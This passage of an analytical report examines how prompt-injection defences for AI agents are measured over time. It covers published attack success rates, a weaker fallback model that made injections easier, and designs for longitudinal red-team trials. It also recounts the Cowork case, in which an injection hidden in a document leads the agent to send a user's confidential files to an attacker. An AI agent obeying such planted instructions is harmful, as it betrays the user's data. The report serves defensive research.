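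The probes did not stop a persistent attacker, even where they worked well. With probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 of 40 against Fable 5.1. The attacker had trained against earlier Claude models and did not revise its methods for the newest ones, so a fully adaptive attacker might do better.

The probes helped less in tests where the agent controlled a computer through its graphical interface. In July, they cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, a reduction of 28%, compared with 70% for the same model in coding. A detector that works well on one kind of task may therefore work less well on another.

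Neither system card reports the false positive rates of the probes or the action classifier in these tests, so the published results can't show whether later safeguards recognise attacks better or just interrupt ordinary work more often.

### When another safeguard makes injections easier

Some of the failures in Anthropic's September results came from a safeguard that reduces the risk of someone misusing Fable 5.1. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving harmful hacking, the software passes it to Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model that is easier to hijack.

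In the test with the older version of Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases it handled. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attacks succeeded in those.

The switch also explains most of the browser failures without auto mode. Anthropic counted 29 successful attacks in 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1, and in 20 of them Opus 4.8 had taken over and followed the injected instructions. Opus 4.8 took over in about 11% of attempts, and about one in six of those roughly 121 attacks succeeded. When no older model took over, about 1% succeeded. Some of that difference may be because scenarios that trigger the hacking classifier are also easier to attack.

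The same change makes Opus 5 look worse over time. With thinking on and no probes, the older Shade attacker's success rate against it rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. The September test was the first to include the switch to Opus 4.8, which handled 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. The attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5, which never switched, was about 0.3% both times. A change to another part of the product can therefore weaken an agent's resistance to injection, even if the main model and the attacks stay the same.

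### Scores on Gray Swan's benchmark

Gray Swan's benchmark allows some comparison between developers. It replays attacks from public contests that had worked on several models, and measures the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds. Anthropic stopped reporting Gray Swan's older benchmark because Claude models scored close to perfect on it.

The July version of the new benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September, Gray Swan had added attacks from later contests, bringing the total to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table shows the success rate within 15 attempts. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

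| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |

The attack success rates for Opus 5 and Fable 5 more than doubled after the update. If Opus 5's results on the 28 old scenarios had stayed the same and every scenario counted equally, attacks would have succeeded about 13.5% of the time in the nine new ones. The September test also allowed switches to an older model, but Anthropic found that these did not make attacks more successful on this benchmark, so the new scenarios and attacks are the most likely explanation. Buyers who rely on a low score against last quarter's attacks are likely to underestimate how often next quarter's will succeed.

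The test conditions behind developers' scores differ. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards against prompt injection, while other companies' public services may have included them, which would favour those companies. On the other hand, developers who take part in Gray Swan's contests may have trained on similar attacks.

Models targeted in the contests usually score worse because contestants tailor their attacks to those models, so Anthropic leaves them out of the comparison. This makes each table fairer but leaves gaps in the record over time, since a model may appear in one version of the benchmark but not the next.

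### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI has published less about particular products. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 lists a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to services such as email. GPT-5.4-thinking had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, the success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Because these attacks were already known, even the higher rate may understate how often an adaptive attacker could succeed.

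The two OpenAI models' results look almost equally good as robustness scores but very different as attack success rates. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, by comparison, GPT-5.5 and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol were about equally vulnerable, with attack success rates of 20.8% and 20.0% within 15 attempts. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection but gave no attack success rate in its model card. The 9.2% figure for Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from the system card of a competitor, Anthropic. Kurakin and colleagues ran their main experiments on newer Gemini models without external defences, so those results do not measure how often attacks succeed against a deployed product with its detectors.

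### Attacks in real traffic

None of these rates shows how often real users suffer an attack. That also depends on how many injections an agent meets:

expected successful attacks = pages read × share with an injection × attack success rate

An agent that reads 10 million pages a day would encounter 100 injections a day if one page in 100,000 carried one. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attack would succeed about every three days. At 0.08%, one would succeed about every 12 days. If attackers then planted ten times as many injections, attacks would succeed more often at the 0.08% rate than they had at the 0.3% rate before the increase.

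Anthropic adds examples from real-world monitoring to a growing library of injections, which it uses to train models and safeguards. OpenAI searches its own traffic for attack techniques to imitate. In these accounts, neither company reports how many injections it has found, what share of pages contained them or how many succeeded. Those figures would omit attacks that nobody noticed, but they would show whether known attacks were becoming more common.

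Chen and colleagues collected injections from real websites, which shows that such attacks also occur outside laboratories. They did not choose the pages at random, so the collection cannot show what share of all pages contain an injection.

Outsiders also find attacks that a developer's published tests do not cover. Anthropic's Claude Cowork is an agent that can work with files on a user's computer. In January 2026, days after its launch, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor found a way to steal those files. According to VentureBeat, the attacker hides an injection in a document that looks like harmless instructions for the agent. If the user puts the document in a folder that Cowork can read, the injection makes the agent send confidential files to the attacker. Cowork restricted outgoing connections but allowed them to Anthropic's servers, and the attack used that exception.

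The attack worked on Opus 4.5, the model for which Anthropic had reported a 1.4% attack success rate in the browser two months earlier. The two results are consistent because the browser test covered a different product and could not have revealed a gap in Cowork's network rules. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack, and VentureBeat does not report that criminals used it. The episode does not show whether Anthropic's testers had missed the route or had found it but not yet closed it.

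As measured attack success rates have fallen, Anthropic has given its browser agent more freedom. In the August 2025 pilot, the agent could not open financial sites, and by default it asked the user before taking high-risk actions. It now asks permission to open a financial site, and it takes other actions without asking if its classifier labels them safe. An attack that succeeds today could therefore do more damage than one that succeeded during the pilot.

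## Study designs that could show improvement or decay

If attacks succeed less often than they did a year ago, the defence may be better, but the attackers may also be weaker or the test easier. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to repeat the same measurements over time and hold constant everything they are not studying.

### Time-aware testing

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) sets three rules for testing a malware detector on later attacks. All training examples must be older than all test examples. Within each test period, the malicious and benign examples must come from the same dates. The test must also contain a realistic share of malicious examples.

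These rules can greatly change a detector's score. Pendlebury and colleagues tested two published detectors on Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. With apps from all three years shuffled together, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the scores were 0.58 and 0.32.

For detectors built on language models, the first rule must also cover the underlying model. Piet and colleagues started from Llama 3.2, released in 2024, and tested on jailbreaks from 2023, so the model's original training text may have included some of them. A cleaner test would use a model whose training data ends before the first test attack appeared.

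Collections of prompt injections easily break the second rule. Fomin combined Enron emails from around 2000 with contest attacks from 2024 and 2025, so a detector could score well partly by distinguishing old text from new.

The third rule matters because F1 depends on how common attacks are. One of the malware detectors, trained mostly on malware, had an F1 of 0.45 when a tenth of the test apps were malicious and 0.94 when nine-tenths were, even though it caught the same share of malware both times. A realistic mix is impractical for email. If one message in 10,000 carries an injection, a sample with 4,300 attacks would need 43 million messages. Researchers can instead measure the true positive rate on attacks and the false positive rate on a separate sample of ordinary mail, then calculate the number of false alarms for any assumed share of attacks.

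Pendlebury and colleagues summarise performance over N periods with a measure called area under time:

AUT = Σ [(f_k + f_(k+1)) / 2] / (N − 1)

Here f_k is the score in period k, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Over two years, a neural network scored 0.64 and the better of the two detectors discussed above scored 0.58. The network was behind for the first few months, so a test at launch would have favoured the detector that did worse over the two years. The average can hide a decline. A detector whose true positive rate falls from 99% to 95% and then 91% has the same area under time as one that stays at 95%, so researchers should also publish the score for each period.

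In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) studied 259,230 Android apps over five years and found less pronounced drift in Windows programs and PDF files. Decay may also differ between kinds of prompt attack, so measuring it on jailbreaks may be a poor guide to decay on injections in email.

### A trial with four arms

Time-aware testing can show how drift affects a detector's performance, but not what human testers add. A two-year trial could measure both by running four copies (arms) of the same email assistant.

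| Detector | No human finds | Human finds feed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing changes after launch | Engineers change filters, rules and permissions, but not the detector |
| Regularly retrained | The developer retrains the detector on newly labelled traffic | As on the left, and testers' attacks also join the training data and prompt other repairs |

With all four arms, researchers can see whether the two defences help each other. Suppose attackers break 60% of scenarios in the unchanged arm, 45% with repairs alone, 40% with retraining alone and 20% with both. Repairs based on human finds then lower the break rate by 15 percentage points when the detector is frozen and by 20 when it is retrained. If attackers instead broke 38% of scenarios with both defences, the repairs would lower the rate by only 2 points more than retraining alone.

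The closest precedent is the malware experiment by McFadden and colleagues, in which a program supplied all the attacks.

Every arm needs the same main model throughout, and the same fallback model if an older one takes over certain requests. Otherwise researchers could mistake a model upgrade for a better detector. An open-weight model is the safest choice because its supplier cannot change or withdraw the researchers' copy. But by the second year, the trial would be studying defences around an outdated model.

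Each quarter, a new panel of human testers attacks all four arms. The testers are separate from the red-teamers whose findings are used to repair the defences, and no arm is trained on the testers' attacks. Each tester should face only one arm, since someone who has broken one could reuse the attack on the next. Testers vary so much in skill that the organisers could first give everyone an hour with a practice system, sort them into groups of four with similar scores, and randomly assign one member of each group to each arm.

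The arm with the unchanged defence also helps compare the skill of successive panels of testers. If one panel breaks that defence half as often as the previous panel did, the drop cannot be due to the defence, which is the same. This comparison works only if the defence's weaknesses stay secret, because a published attack would make the next panel look more skilled than it is.

An automated attacker gets a fixed number of queries against each arm. Ideally, the researchers run both the version from the start of the trial and the best one currently available. A change in the original version's results suggests that the defence has changed, and the difference between the two versions' results shows how far attackers have advanced.

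Each quarter, the study tests detectors on the same set of old attacks, which no arm may use for training. A frozen detector should give these attacks exactly the same scores every time. If it doesn't, something in the test has changed, such as the software that extracts text from an email. If a retrained detector's score falls, that would mean it has become worse at catching old attacks.

The anchor, a fixed set of attacks, cannot replace attackers who adapt. When McFadden and colleagues took altered malware that had evaded one detector and tried it on others, 43.3% of it evaded them too. When their program instead applied its learned strategy to each new detector, 78.8% of the malware evaded detection within 20 queries.

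### Matching cost and false alarms

All four arms need the same total budget, because an arm with twice the budget should do better. The unchanged arm has no repair or retraining costs, so it could spend that money on a larger detector or more labelled examples at the start. The dated jailbreak study did not match its detectors on cost.

Equal spending also makes the trial relevant to a company deciding whether to pay for labels or testers. Pendlebury and colleagues found that the first labels helped most. Over two years, labelling the 709 new apps (1%) that one detector classified with the least confidence raised its area under time from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 raised it only to 0.82. The full set would take 900 days to label at 80 apps a day, an estimate they cite for an average company. If injection detectors behave similarly, a company could move much of a large labelling budget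 to red-teaming without losing much accuracy.

The researchers could set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% on last quarter's ordinary mail, then measure the rate on this quarter's. At 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 messages would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to distinguish that rate from 0.15%. In arms with human repairs, the researchers would also need to measure how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes, because a new rule or a removed permission can disrupt work without triggering the detector.

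### What to measure each quarter

The true positive rate at the chosen false positive rate measures only the detector. The researchers also need to measure the whole assistant, using the share of scenarios in which attackers succeed within a set number of attempts.

Effort to first success is the number of attempts or hours a tester needs to break a scenario. The calculation has to include testers who never succeed. If four of ten testers succeed after 20, 35, 60 and 90 attempts and the other six stop at 200 without success, the median is 47.5 attempts for the four who succeeded but above 200 for the whole group. A curve showing the share of all testers who had succeeded by each number of attempts avoids the error of leaving out the unsuccessful ones.

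A third measure is the number of new techniques per thousand attempts, which depends heavily on what counts as a technique. Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in their contest's attacks, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, and the team settled on 27 strategies. A trial should therefore fix its categories before the first quarter and have people sort the attacks without knowing which arm or quarter they came from. The rate will tend to fall as the list of known techniques grows, even if no defence improves, so the comparison between arms matters more than the trend within any one arm.

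An attack may succeed once by luck, so *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also measures reproducibility, or whether an attack works again in independent trials. The organisers of a red-teaming study might count an attack only if it succeeds in at least three of five replays.

The last measure is the number of days from discovery to repair, which is the part of the delay between a new technique and its repair that a company can control. A repair should count as complete only when the attack and a set of variations on it fail. As with effort, the measure must include unfinished cases, or a company could improve its average by never repairing the hardest problems.

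### Estimating what every team missed

Two teams that search independently can estimate how many techniques neither of them found. Suppose one finds 30, the other finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all techniques, its 24 are 40% of a total of 60. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Chapman's version corrects for small numbers:

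N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

With n₁ = 30, n₂ = 24 and m = 12 in common, N is about 59. The teams found 42 different techniques between them, so they missed about 17. The usual 95% interval for the total runs from about 42 to 75, so the number missed could be anywhere from almost none to more than 30.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture estimates since 1992 to judge how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). The estimates tend to be too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) attributes this to assumptions in the method that software work does not fully meet.

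One of these assumptions is that every technique is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 40 easy techniques, each of which a team has a 70% chance of finding, and 60 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. Each team will find about 31, with about 20 in common, mostly easy ones. The estimate is about 49, when the true total is 100. If the teams read the same blogs, their findings overlap more and the estimate falls further. If the organisers tell the teams to divide the work, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

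Errors in matching the lists can make the estimate too high or too low. In wildlife studies, a misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, which inflates the count, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains. Counting one trick as two because two teams described it differently would also inflate the estimate, while counting two different tricks as one would make it too low.

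Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture against known totals by using several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken. In the main experiment, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. In simulations where two logs lost 20% more of the actions that the third could not record, the interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so nothing in the output revealed the problem. Capture-recapture estimates from red teams' findings could fail in a similar way if the teams tend to miss the same techniques.

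More red teams would improve the capture-recapture estimate, since *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no model accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more teams, researchers can use models that allow for differences between testers and between faults. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes such models for crowdsourced software testing. Even then, the estimate covers only techniques that the teams could have found in the scenarios they were given, so it excludes any that nobody has invented yet.

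### How many attacks a comparison needs

Small declines are hard to detect. To compare two periods with true positive rates p₁ and p₂, a study needs about this many attacks in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent change to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a fall from 95.8% to 94.5%, as with the frozen detector in the dated jailbreak study, takes roughly 4,300 attacks per period, while detecting a fall from 98% to 83.5%, as in the earlier example of a new technique, takes about 60.

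Comparing two detectors on the same attacks takes fewer attacks than testing each on a separate set, because only the attacks on which they disagree show a difference between them. If one detector catches 1.5% of attacks that the other misses, and misses 0.2% that the other catches, about 800 attacks are enough to detect the difference of 1.3 points. This helps when comparing study arms, but not when comparing quarters, because the attacks differ from one quarter to the next.

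The formula assumes independent attacks, and rewordings of one attack are not independent. A detector that recognises a role-playing story will probably catch it again with a different harmful request at the end, so the second test adds little information. If each attack appears in m versions, n prompts are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same attack. Piet and colleagues used about 40 versions of each template, so if ρ were 0.5, their 3,000 prompts would be worth about 150 independent attacks. Writing ten times as many versions would barely raise that number, whereas doubling the number of templates would double it. The study's published margins of error do not address this problem, because they come from retraining the detector with different random seeds and not from sampling different attacks.

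With 150 independent attacks per quarter, a trial could reliably detect a fall from 95.8% to about 87%, but not a much smaller one. Eight quarters of results could reveal a slower decline if it continued throughout the trial. Organisers should therefore pay for attacks from many different people and techniques before paying for more versions of each attack.

### What different results would mean

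Human yield, the number of successful attacks per thousand attempts, is especially easy to misread because it can fall when the defence is stronger or when the red-team panel is tired. Only the other measurements can show which is the cause.

| Result | Most likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Human yield falls in every arm, including the unchanged one | A weaker, tired or less motivated panel | Practice scores, hours worked and the original automated attacker's results |
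| Human yield falls only in arms with repairs, and both automated attackers do worse there too | A stronger defence | Whether the assistant still completes as many ordinary tasks |
| Human yield falls only in arms with repairs, but the automated attackers do as well as before | Repairs that stop only the techniques people favour, or testers who gave up on a harder target | Attempts per tester and the techniques that still work |
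| The newest automated attacker does better in every arm, while the original one does not | Stronger attackers, not a weaker defence | Whether both had the same number of queries |
| The true positive rate on new attacks falls for frozen detectors but not for retrained ones | Drift that retraining can follow | Whether the fall is larger than chance would explain |
| The true positive rate holds, but the false positive rate rises | A change in ordinary mail | Which kinds of message cause the new false alarms |
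| Defences stop old attacks as often as before, but more new attacks succeed | A defence that fits the old attacks too closely, or better attackers | The original automated attacker's results |
| A retrained detector misses more of the old attacks | Retraining that weakened earlier skills, perhaps through wrong labels | A sample of the new training labels |
| A frozen detector's scores on the old attacks change | A fault in the test | Text extraction, software versions and thresholds |
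| Human yield holds, but testers find fewer new techniques | Testers reusing what already works | The same figures in the unchanged arm |
| Repairs arrive sooner, but human yield does not fall | Repairs that are too narrow, or a backlog of other weaknesses | Variations on the repaired attacks |
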